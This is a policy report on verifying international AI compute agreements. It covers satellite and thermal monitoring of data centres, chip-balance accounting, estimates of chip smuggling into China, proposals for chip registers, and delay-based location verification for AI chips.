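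Thermal images could help because they show which equipment is giving off heat. The satellite operator SatVu sells them at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that they reveal when a data centre starts running and which parts of it are active. The company gives no accuracy figures, and its example is a bitcoin mine in Texas. At Abilene, the analytics company SynMax used drone thermal images of the heat exchangers, which it says show whether a building's chips are working or the building merely has power. A drone has to fly close to the site, so a verifier could rarely use one in a country that hadn't agreed to it.

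Heat can't show what the chips are computing, because a training run and a busy chatbot can both keep them hot. Clouds also block thermal infrared, as they do visible light.

### Checking what companies claim

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests imagery on two known sites. One is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and a free image from the day before showed disturbed ground inside a marked-out perimeter. In April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and parts of the frame still seemed to be missing in August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also said that the data centre would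 be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later changed its schedule to complete an initial phase in December 2026.

The other site is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which houses about 200,000 chips. The study identified a third substation about as large as one with a planned capacity of 150 MW, and inferred that it could supply about the same. The local utility's announcement of another 150 MW supported this. Epoch AI's cooling method gave a much less precise estimate for the site, roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

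Overhead images also exposed an apparent breach of a rule at Colossus. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that imagery reveals little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The study acknowledges that cameras can't see indoor equipment, but the turbine case shows that an agreement could still use imagery to check rules about things outdoors.

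### Most of the evidence comes from sites nobody hid

Epoch AI's accuracy figures come from sites where it had something to compare with its estimates, such as a permit or a company statement. Most sites in its database are in the United States, where many local governments publish permits and companies like Oracle describe their progress to investors. A government hiding a data centre would publish neither. The accuracy figures can be used to judge how well a verifier could measure a site it had already found, but they are almost no help in estimating its chance of finding a secret one.

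The visual clues also differ between countries. Substations in China are often inside buildings, as are some in the UAE, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors in all countries. Epoch AI argued when it launched the database that large chillers are hard to hide, but it has since described Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside and can still house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. A builder can therefore defeat the cooling method with an ordinary commercial design, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

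The Federation of American Scientists doubts that imagery is suited to finding even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Smaller data centres can occupy existing offices or industrial buildings. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites under 100 MW, which could together hold significant computing power.

A single site below that size could be enough for a serious violation. A data centre drawing just under 100 MW in total might have about 71 MW for IT equipment. At Abilene's ratio of computing power to electricity, that would power about 88,000 H100e, enough to complete the forbidden 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example in about 33 days.

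### More satellites and faster searching

The supply of detailed satellite images is growing. The American satellite company Planet Labs has opened a factory in Berlin that could eventually build up to 60 satellites a year, according to the company's *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin* (2026). These satellites should take images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which Epoch AI needs to count the fans on a cooling unit. More frequent images would help observers follow construction and make it harder for a builder to hide work between satellite passes.

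Software is also speeding up the analysis. Operators already use AI to pick out areas of interest, as AsiaOne's *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* reports. The Chinese company Chang Guang trained a model on images from its Jilin-1 satellites to identify aircraft, warships and military installations, according to Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*. Data centres are harder to identify because they look like many other buildings, and the Federation of American Scientists describes automatic detection as still mostly conceptual.

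False alarms would be a serious problem for such a system. Suppose a country had 100,000 large industrial buildings, ten of which were secret data centres. A system that caught 90 per cent of the secret sites and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other buildings would produce nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. It would still narrow the search from 100,000 buildings to about 1,000.

### Who can withhold the images

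Outside analysts depend on a few satellite operators and on the governments that regulate them. Ukraine had been getting commercial satellite images through a US government programme, so the US government was able to suspend Ukraine's access in March 2025 without affecting other customers.

Restrictions became much broader in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Planet delayed new images of the region by four days and then by two weeks. Planet and Vantor, another large American operator, both called their restrictions their own decisions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Vantor said its controls can also limit who buys older images. In April, Planet began withholding images indefinitely at the US government's request, according to ETV Bharat's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs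 Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026). The policy was backdated to 9 March and allowed exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, thought it was the first restriction on such a large region, according to Gohd's *'It probably will start a precedent'* (2026).

Planet restored its Middle East images in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But by the end of November it was limiting them again at Washington's request, as Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reports.

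The EU can also restrict access to its free satellite images. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found an apparent 24-hour delay in Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellite images. A week later, the European Commission confirmed that it was restricting some images but wouldn't say where, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). In July, the EU had announced a delay for images of the Gulf of Oman at the request of the United States, but it withdrew the decision two weeks later, according to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone*.

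The stated reasons for these measures were security and the war, not AI. But Planet's restricted area covered the Gulf states, including the UAE, where Khazna is building the Ajman data centre. The United States had recently cleared the UAE to buy advanced chips. Anyone using Planet's images to check data centres in the restricted area would have lost access to new images for months.

The harm a restriction does depends on its length. Building 1 at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to operation, so a delay of a day or even two weeks would hardly matter for spotting construction. But a two-week delay would cover nearly half of a 29-day training run in an existing data centre. If an operator keeps photographing an area and releases the images later, analysts can reconstruct what happened, although they may be too late to act on it.

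Buying from several companies gives limited protection. US law allows restrictions on any company headquartered in the United States that operates high-resolution satellites, so a single order could affect both Planet and Vantor. Epoch AI also uses images from Airbus, a European company, which would help unless European governments acted at the same time, as the EU's July decision shows they might. Germany has bought dedicated use of Planet satellites and a data platform hosted in Europe, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026), but its supplier is still American.

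Restrictions on commercial satellite images would hurt large states less, because they have their own reconnaissance satellites. In an agreement between the United States and China, such restrictions would most harm researchers, smaller countries and any international body judging a dispute between the two. The US government could conceivably also restrict American companies' images of American data centres, though there is no sign that it plans to.

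### Power generated on site

Developers increasingly generate power at or near their data centres. Abilene uses both on-site gas and grid electricity. The energy-research company Cleanview traces about 1,180 MW of gas turbines to the project through equipment orders and an air-permit application. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state border in Mississippi, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

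On-site generation makes grid records less useful, since a data centre with its own power station may draw little from the public network. But for a large, openly built site, it probably makes imagery more informative. Turbines have recognisable exhaust stacks, give off heat and need fuel, and at Colossus they revealed the apparent permit breach. A violator might do better to put chips beside an existing factory or power station, where extra turbines and heat would attract less notice. This is conjecture, as is the idea that analysts would miss the additions.

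On-site power also complicates the estimates. Counting backup generators used to give a fair estimate of a site's peak demand, but Epoch AI finds that backup capacity at the largest data centres is now often much lower than peak demand. Where there are turbines nearby, analysts have to decide which ones belong to the site.

### Underground, dispersed and orbital sites

Small data centres in ordinary buildings already exist, but it is unclear whether a government could secretly assemble enough of them for a forbidden project. Splitting 100 MW among ten buildings would make each one less noticeable, but the owner would need more deliveries, more staff and a way to train models across several sites.

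Putting a large site underground would hide the building and could hide most of its cooling equipment. The owner would still have to excavate the site, supply it with power and get rid of the heat. A satellite might detect the excavation, but analysts could mistake it for a mine, a tunnel or a military shelter. No public test has measured how often they would make this mistake with AI data centres, so any detection probability for an underground site is a guess.

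Large data centres in orbit are still proposals. Powering 100,000 H100s takes about 130 MW, which would require roughly 380,000 square metres of solar panels, or more than 50 football pitches, if the panels turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. The panels could be on one structure or spread over many satellites, and more efficient chips would need less panel area. The hardware would be difficult to hide, because rocket launches are conspicuous and several countries track objects in orbit. Finding out what it was for could be harder than on the ground, because there would be no local permits or construction workers, and inspectors couldn't visit.

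### What images can settle

Images can sometimes disprove a claim on their own, for example by showing incomplete foundations when a company says that a building's frame is finished. They can also show when construction started, how big a site is and what equipment stands outside. Chips can't run for long without electricity and cooling, so analysts can use the visible power and cooling equipment to put a rough upper limit on a known site's computing power. To be safe, they have to assume that the site uses the most efficient chips available and that some equipment may be indoors, so the limit can be several times higher than the site's actual computing power.

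It takes other evidence to show that the chips have arrived, what type they are, who is using them and what they are computing.

If analysts search the available images of a country and find nothing, the country is unlikely to have a new gigawatt campus, but it could still have a site under 100 MW in an old factory. To rule that out, a verifier would also need to know whether enough chips are unaccounted for to fill such a site.

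## Counting chips through the supply chain

To find out how many chips are missing in a country, a verifier can keep a chip balance. This starts with the chips in the country at the beginning of a period, adds those it makes or imports, and subtracts those it exports or retires. The result is the number that inspectors should find at the end. Nuclear inspectors do the same sum for uranium and plutonium. Here is an example with invented figures:

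| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 |
| Made in the country | +200,000 |
| Imported | +300,000 |
| Exported | −50,000 |
| Retired | −100,000 |
| Expected at the end | 1,350,000 |
| Found by inspectors | 1,300,000 |
| Missing | 50,000 |

If the missing chips were H100s in one data centre, they could complete the forbidden 10^26 FLOP run in about two months. But the count may also be short because owners threw away broken chips without reporting it, or because a shipment is still on a lorry.

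The opening stock may also be wrong. The first year's opening stock is the regime's baseline, and any error in it carries over into every later year. A 5 per cent error in this baseline could explain the whole gap, or hide another gap of the same size.

Retirement is probably the easiest entry to falsify, since an owner could report 20,000 chips as scrap and move them to another building. Inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed. They would also need to record models and serial numbers, because an owner could replace new chips with the same number of old ones without changing the total. Between counts, the verifier needs continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved, altered or replaced the counted chips.

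### Why follow chips rather than search for sites

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommend tracking both chips and data centres but expect tracking chips to be more reliable. Secret data centres may be difficult to find, and better methods of distributed training will let many small ones work as one. Chips are also closer than buildings to the activity that a rule would restrict, and their supply chain has few companies.

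TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of global AI compute at the end of 2025. A verifier with access to the records of TSMC, a few chip designers and these five owners could establish most of a baseline.

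Public counts also suggest that chips are easier to account for than sites. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the AI supercomputers in one public dataset, which runs to July 2025, represent only 10 to 20 per cent of global computing capacity. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. *How to Catch a GPU* traced 78 per cent of chips to an owner. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of counting chips, because a verifier can know that Microsoft owns a chip without knowing which building it is in.

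Scher and Thiergart propose locating existing chips through declarations and inspections, or recording new ones as they leave the factory. Security cameras or features on the chips would then show whether any chips had moved. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Export controls help by keeping most chips in a few countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

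Without inspectors, analysts have to reconstruct the balance from commercial records. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and the work of financial analysts. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes data on the processor dies, memory and packaging capacity that chip designers use. These data could be used to check the sales estimates, since a company can't ship more chips than it has parts for.

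Commercial records can become less useful without anyone intending it. In 2025, Nvidia began reporting revenue by the customer's billing address instead of the goods' destination, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025). Chips sent to Malaysia but billed to Singapore would no longer appear as Malaysian sales.

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

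Smuggled chips already leave a gap in the chip balance. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total compute and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain, a step Epoch AI calls diversion, and then reach a user in China, usually through a resale. Epoch AI therefore estimated the number of smuggled chips twice, once from each step.

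For diversion, it started with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. These describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100e. Some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some smuggling has never come to light, so Epoch AI adjusted the total in both directions. In simplified form:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share of the allegations that is true ÷ share of smuggling that has been detected.

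Nobody knows the last two values, so Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is. Epoch AI used a median of 80 per cent and a range of 61 to 94 per cent for the accuracy of the reports, with further discounts for individual cases. It used a median of about 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate, though a footnote lists the upper limit as 60. The simulation produced a median of 530,000 H100e and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

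Most of this uncertainty comes from the detection rate. At a rate of 25 per cent, a total of 530,000 H100e implies that about 130,000 of the alleged amount really reached China. With the same 130,000, a detection rate of 10 per cent would raise the total to 1.3 million, and a rate of 80 per cent would lower it to about 160,000.

The evidence for the detection rate is indirect. Epoch AI drew on estimates that the authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. The rate includes smuggling discovered years later, so it is a poor guide to the chance of detection within the breakout time.

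Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. Selling these chips is legal in China, so vendors advertise and talk to journalists. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops the next month. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each normally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States restricted even the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through vendors and brokers, and scaled up its estimate to include the rest. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

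### How far to trust the estimate

Epoch AI combined the two simulations by averaging their draws, with more weight on diversion. This makes the interval narrower than either original, because a high draw from one simulation is often averaged with a lower draw from the other. Averaging is reasonable if the errors in the two simulations tend to cancel out. But if one method is sound and the other is badly wrong, there is no particular reason to expect the average to be right. If Epoch AI had instead picked one of the two simulations at random for each draw, the lower end of the interval would have been between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper end between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

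Earlier estimates are similar, but they provide little independent support. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its resale estimate on CNAS's method. If CNAS was wrong about the number of vendors or their sales, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

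ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes a more independent check. One analyst counts the chips that China has obtained by every route, and another works out how many it needs to train and run its models. If the second figure were much higher than the first, the count would probably be missing some chips. The comparison can't reveal chips that sit idle or run models nobody knows about.

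The estimates agree that smuggling has grown quickly. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023, or perhaps the low thousands. Epoch AI's median estimates are 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. Epoch AI doesn't predict whether the growth will continue, since the authorities have broken up several large operations and the United States has loosened its controls on paper.

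### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for 89 per cent of the alleged compute in Epoch AI's database, and neither allegation has been fully proven.

In the larger case, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the American server manufacturer Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China. Epoch AI counts these servers as roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment says that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and describes most of the intermediary's orders as diverted. Epoch AI therefore assumes in its model that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers was diverted to China.

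One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to go on trial on 2 November 2026, and the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors haven't charged the company itself. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore is also investigating, and that its Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent, which the company disputes.

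The alleged method shows how smugglers could defeat a physical count. According to Tom's Hardware, workers used hair dryers to loosen the serial-number labels on real servers and moved the labels to dummies. A US Commerce Department officer inspected the supposedly stored servers in December 2025, but the indictment says the real ones had already gone to China. Switching on a sample of the machines might have exposed the dummies. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, about 29 months before the charges became public.

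The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a small chip balance. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 chips as about 111,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), because most of them seem to be newer and faster than the H100.

This gap doesn't prove smuggling. Epoch AI classes the evidence as investigative reporting, which is weaker than an indictment, and its model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. The research group C4ADS (2026) adds that Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and that its owners may have ties to China. That is a reason to investigate further, but a verifier would still need to find the chips or trace their sale.

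The proven cases are much smaller. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in a case involving H100 and H200 chips worth $160 million. Prosecutors quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) said he had labelled shipments as adapters and other ordinary equipment. Epoch AI's database lists 1,776 H100s for this case, less than 1 per cent of its total.

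### Comparing both sides of a border

Another way to look for missing chips is to compare trade records, because the exporting and importing countries should record the same shipment. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling through Malaysia. Differences in how the two countries classify goods could also explain part of it.

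The suspicious shipments appear in Chinese records, probably because the Chinese importer has less reason to lie than the exporter. But under an agreement between rivals, a government that wanted to hide its chips could stop publishing the figures or record servers under another category.

Malaysia is improving its own checks. Last year it introduced permits for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips. In October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million that had been declared as electrical components (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). They had seized 72 servers in June. About 260 seizures the size of October's would be needed to match the $3.2 billion gap in the trade records.

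### The same hidden stock in a larger world

How much the smuggled chips matter depends partly on how many other chips exist. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If the world stock grew at that rate from about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, it would reach 200 million by mid-2028. The table compares the same 660,000 H100e with both totals.

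| | World stock of 22 million H100e | World stock of 200 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden stock | 660,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e |
| Share of the world stock | 3% | 0.33% |
| Time to complete a 10^26 FLOP run | 4.4 days | 4.4 days |
| Effect of a 1% error in the world count | 220,000 H100e | 2 million H100e |

The smaller share of hidden chips reduces the danger that a violator overtakes everyone else, because the others would have far more chips. It doesn't reduce the danger that someone uses the hidden chips to complete a particular training run.

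Hidden chips become harder to detect in the accounts as the world's total stock grows. With 22 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in the world, a count accurate to 1 per cent could show that 660,000 were missing. With 200 million, the likely error would be 2 million, about three times the number hidden. The verifier would have to count more precisely each year to detect the same number of missing chips.

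The run times in the table assume that one violator has all the chips in one place. This is almost certainly false of the smuggled chips, because they went to many buyers, and some are probably serving ordinary customers. But the total would be large for a single project. Epoch AI compares it with the compute that the American AI company xAI had at the end of 2025.

### When a country makes its own chips

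An Nvidia chip that goes to China legally leaves records with its designer, its manufacturer, a server company, shippers and at least one foreign customs service. Most of these records are outside China's control. A chip that Huawei makes for a Chinese customer may leave hardly any records abroad. It counts as domestic production in the chip balance, and foreigners mostly can't check that entry, although they can check imports.

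Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The comparison uses rated speeds, which may not match real performance, and excludes smuggled chips. Nvidia's official sales to China had paused after the United States tightened controls on its H20 chip.

Huawei's output is still small by world standards. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

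But a small share of a large total can still be a lot of chips. If Nvidia sold, say, 20 million H100e in a year, 4 per cent would be 800,000, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. A foreign analyst who underestimated Huawei's output by a quarter would miss 200,000 H100e in a year.

Foreign suppliers can still provide some evidence, because Huawei depends on them for parts. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Memory makers' sales records could therefore help set an upper limit on the number of chips Huawei makes. Stockpiled or smuggled memory would make this limit less reliable, and a large Chinese memory industry would eventually make it useless.

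Export controls may help verification now but harm it later. They keep chips in fewer countries, but they also give China a stronger incentive to make chips where outsiders can't count them. Selling China more American chips would weaken that incentive, but this is a serious drawback for anyone who wants China to have less compute. CFR calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest.

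### How much Plan A would leave untracked

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The proposal describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a joint agreement. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the plan, says that the two governments would track 98.5 per cent of AI chips through audited data centres called "whitesites". It says that the verification technology would take one or two years to develop, and that the plan assumes ten years before untrackable compute becomes feasible. These figures are assumptions in a scenario, and no existing system has tracked close to 98.5 per cent of the world's chips.

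The remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 330,000 H100e of the world stock at the end of 2025, or three million of a stock of 200 million. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. That is 0.25 per cent of the total, and less than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A thorough first count might find many of those smuggled chips in ordinary commercial use, so the scenario isn't necessarily too optimistic, but it does depend on the two governments finding enough of them.

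Some readers objected that registering every chip would create an "Orwellian dystopia". In the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander compares this with objecting to long-standing rules for ordinary products like eggs or milk. The comparison fits a register of factories and large owners better than it fits searches of private buildings for missing chips.

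### Should governments register chips before they have an agreement?

Supporters of early registration think governments should start recording chips now, even though the United States and China have not agreed to any limits. *OHGOOD* proposes giving each new AI chip a unique identifier at manufacture, which a non-profit register would store with details of the chip. The case for starting early depends on three premises.

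The longer chips go unregistered, the more of them inspectors would later have to find. Smuggling has grown, and the records of legitimate sales may become less complete as owners resell chips or go out of business.

The objection is that old chips soon lose their importance. If the world stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the chips that existed when a register opened would make up at most 16 per cent of the total after two years and 6 per cent after three. Some would also have broken down. A late register would therefore cover most of the world's computing power fairly quickly.

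This is a good answer if a violator needs to keep up with the leading developers. It is much weaker if the agreement prohibits training runs of a fixed size, because old chips can perform such a run for as long as they work. Anyone who wants a permanent limit on capability therefore has a stronger reason to register chips early than someone who mainly wants to prevent one country from overtaking another.

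**Hiding chips becomes easier.** More efficient chips fit into smaller buildings, distributed training makes them easier to spread out, and domestic production leaves no foreign records. Plan A's ten-year window reflects a similar concern.

But verification also improves over time. Malaysia's permits and the November rule on remote access didn't exist two years ago, and future chips may be able to report their location. Plan A also predicts that lie detectors and privacy-preserving monitoring will make covert projects easier to detect by 2040. Governments that wait might therefore get a better system for less money.

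Future technology would help more with finding chips than with reconstructing their history. A better sensor in 2030 could reveal a hidden data centre, but inspectors would still need records from 2026 to establish how many chips a factory produced that year. Some of these records already exist in the files of TSMC, Nvidia and their customers, so governments could preserve much of the baseline by requiring companies to keep them. This requirement would be cheaper than a full register and reveal less information, but it wouldn't detect false records or later unrecorded sales.

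Scher and Thiergart say most of the verification approaches they discuss need years of research before they can be used. They want early work on tracking existing chips and the supply chain, on secure processors that monitor AI chips, and on data centres that rival governments would both trust. They think one version of the secure processor could be ready in under two years and then added to existing chips. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise argues that research and government policy now could make later agreements cheaper and less risky for security.

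Governments risk committing to a method before they know whether it works. A faulty security feature could end up in millions of chips, and companies that had paid for it would resist replacing it. This is a strong argument against requiring new hardware immediately, but not against funding prototypes or recording serial numbers.

Even a simple register needs a definition of which chips belong in it. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American export limits, and China imported about 220,000 H100e of it before the United States restricted it too. A register based on the earlier limits would have left out all of these chips. *OHGOOD* suggests including doubtful cases, because it's easy to remove a chip from the register later but hard to find one that nobody recorded.

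A register that starts before an agreement will also be incomplete, because the United States can ask American companies for their records and press its allies to do the same, but it can't make Huawei take part. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, so such a register could cover most of the world's chips while missing many of those that American officials most want to count. If Washington kept the register to itself, China would object that it couldn't see the count of American chips. Each government would probably want to see the other's baseline before handing over its own.

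## Chips that report where they are

A chip register goes out of date as soon as an owner moves a chip. To notice the move, a verifier has to send an inspector or get a signal from the chip itself. GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and anyone can fake them for about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that studies chip smuggling. The institute recommends locating a chip by timing how long it takes to answer a message.

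### How a delay limits the distance

The method relies on attestation, in which a chip proves its identity or state to a remote party with a cryptographic message. Nvidia's recent data centre chips each contain a secret key for this purpose. A location check has four steps:

1. A landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a random number (the challenge) and starts a clock.
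2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't replay an old reply.
4. The landmark multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond lost in these ways adds 100 km to the limit.

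With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. Export-control officials need less than that, since they mainly want to know that a chip isn't in a forbidden country. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a reply to a landmark there within 19 milliseconds would rule out China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show the same. The number of landmarks a verifier needs therefore depends heavily on where the chips are supposed to be.

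### Why a chip can look farther away but not nearer

An owner can delay a reply, for example by routing it indirectly. This widens the circle of possible locations, but it can't falsely confirm that the chip is in a particular country. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a badly delayed reply might be consistent with a chip anywhere on Earth, which would itself look suspicious.

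Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an owner with unusually fast private links could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Ordinary internet traffic is slower than light in fibre, so some systems estimate distance by comparing a delay with typical traffic. A faster link can make that estimate wrong, but not a limit based on the speed of the signal.

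Even the limit holds only if the signal went through fibre. Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second, so the 1,000 km in the example would become 1,500 km. A cautious verifier should use the higher speed and accept a larger circle. To rule out China, a reply would then have to reach the landmark in Kuala Lumpur within about 12.7 milliseconds.

The location check assumes that only the chip can produce the signature. If someone copied the chip's signing key into a device near the landmark, that device could answer promptly while the chip worked in another country. Copying the key would be difficult, because it is inside the chip and reaching it takes highly specialised tools. But Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia didn't design this protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. A government with a good laboratory might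 manage such an attack, even if a smuggling ring couldn't. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection for the key would make location claims much more trustworthy.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips without a key. Tiny manufacturing differences mean that no two chips behave exactly alike. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which the parts reach it serves as a fingerprint. The verifier would record fingerprints before the chips go on sale. Later it would send each chip a number that changes the race, so the owner couldn't reuse an old answer.

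They tested this on 24 rented H200s, running each of two such numbers ten times per chip, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the register and tried to match the other two to it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time.

A real verifier would have to tell apart millions of chips instead of 24, and Tee and Happel say that heat, transport or age might change a fingerprint. They also warn that an owner who sped up the program, which takes about 2.9 seconds per run, could use the time saved to hide a move. A 1 per cent gain would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. For now, the fingerprint is better at showing which chip replied than where it is.

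### How well it has worked in tests

Avellar and Grunewald's paper, also published by IAPS, gives delay-based location its highest rating for effectiveness, which they define as difficult to evade even for a well-resourced group with links to a state. The rating is their judgement, and they give no measurements of accuracy. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier IAPS report, according to which moderately advanced adversaries could still manipulate the method.

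The main practical evidence they cite is a "rudimentary" prototype for Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the H100 demonstration used rented Google servers as landmarks, so a verifier may not have to build its own network. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a verifier's own network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the software, which is very little compared with the value of the chips.

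IAPS puts the precision of location estimates at about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) reports locating internet addresses to within 100 km across much of the area it covered, but it didn't test AI chips.

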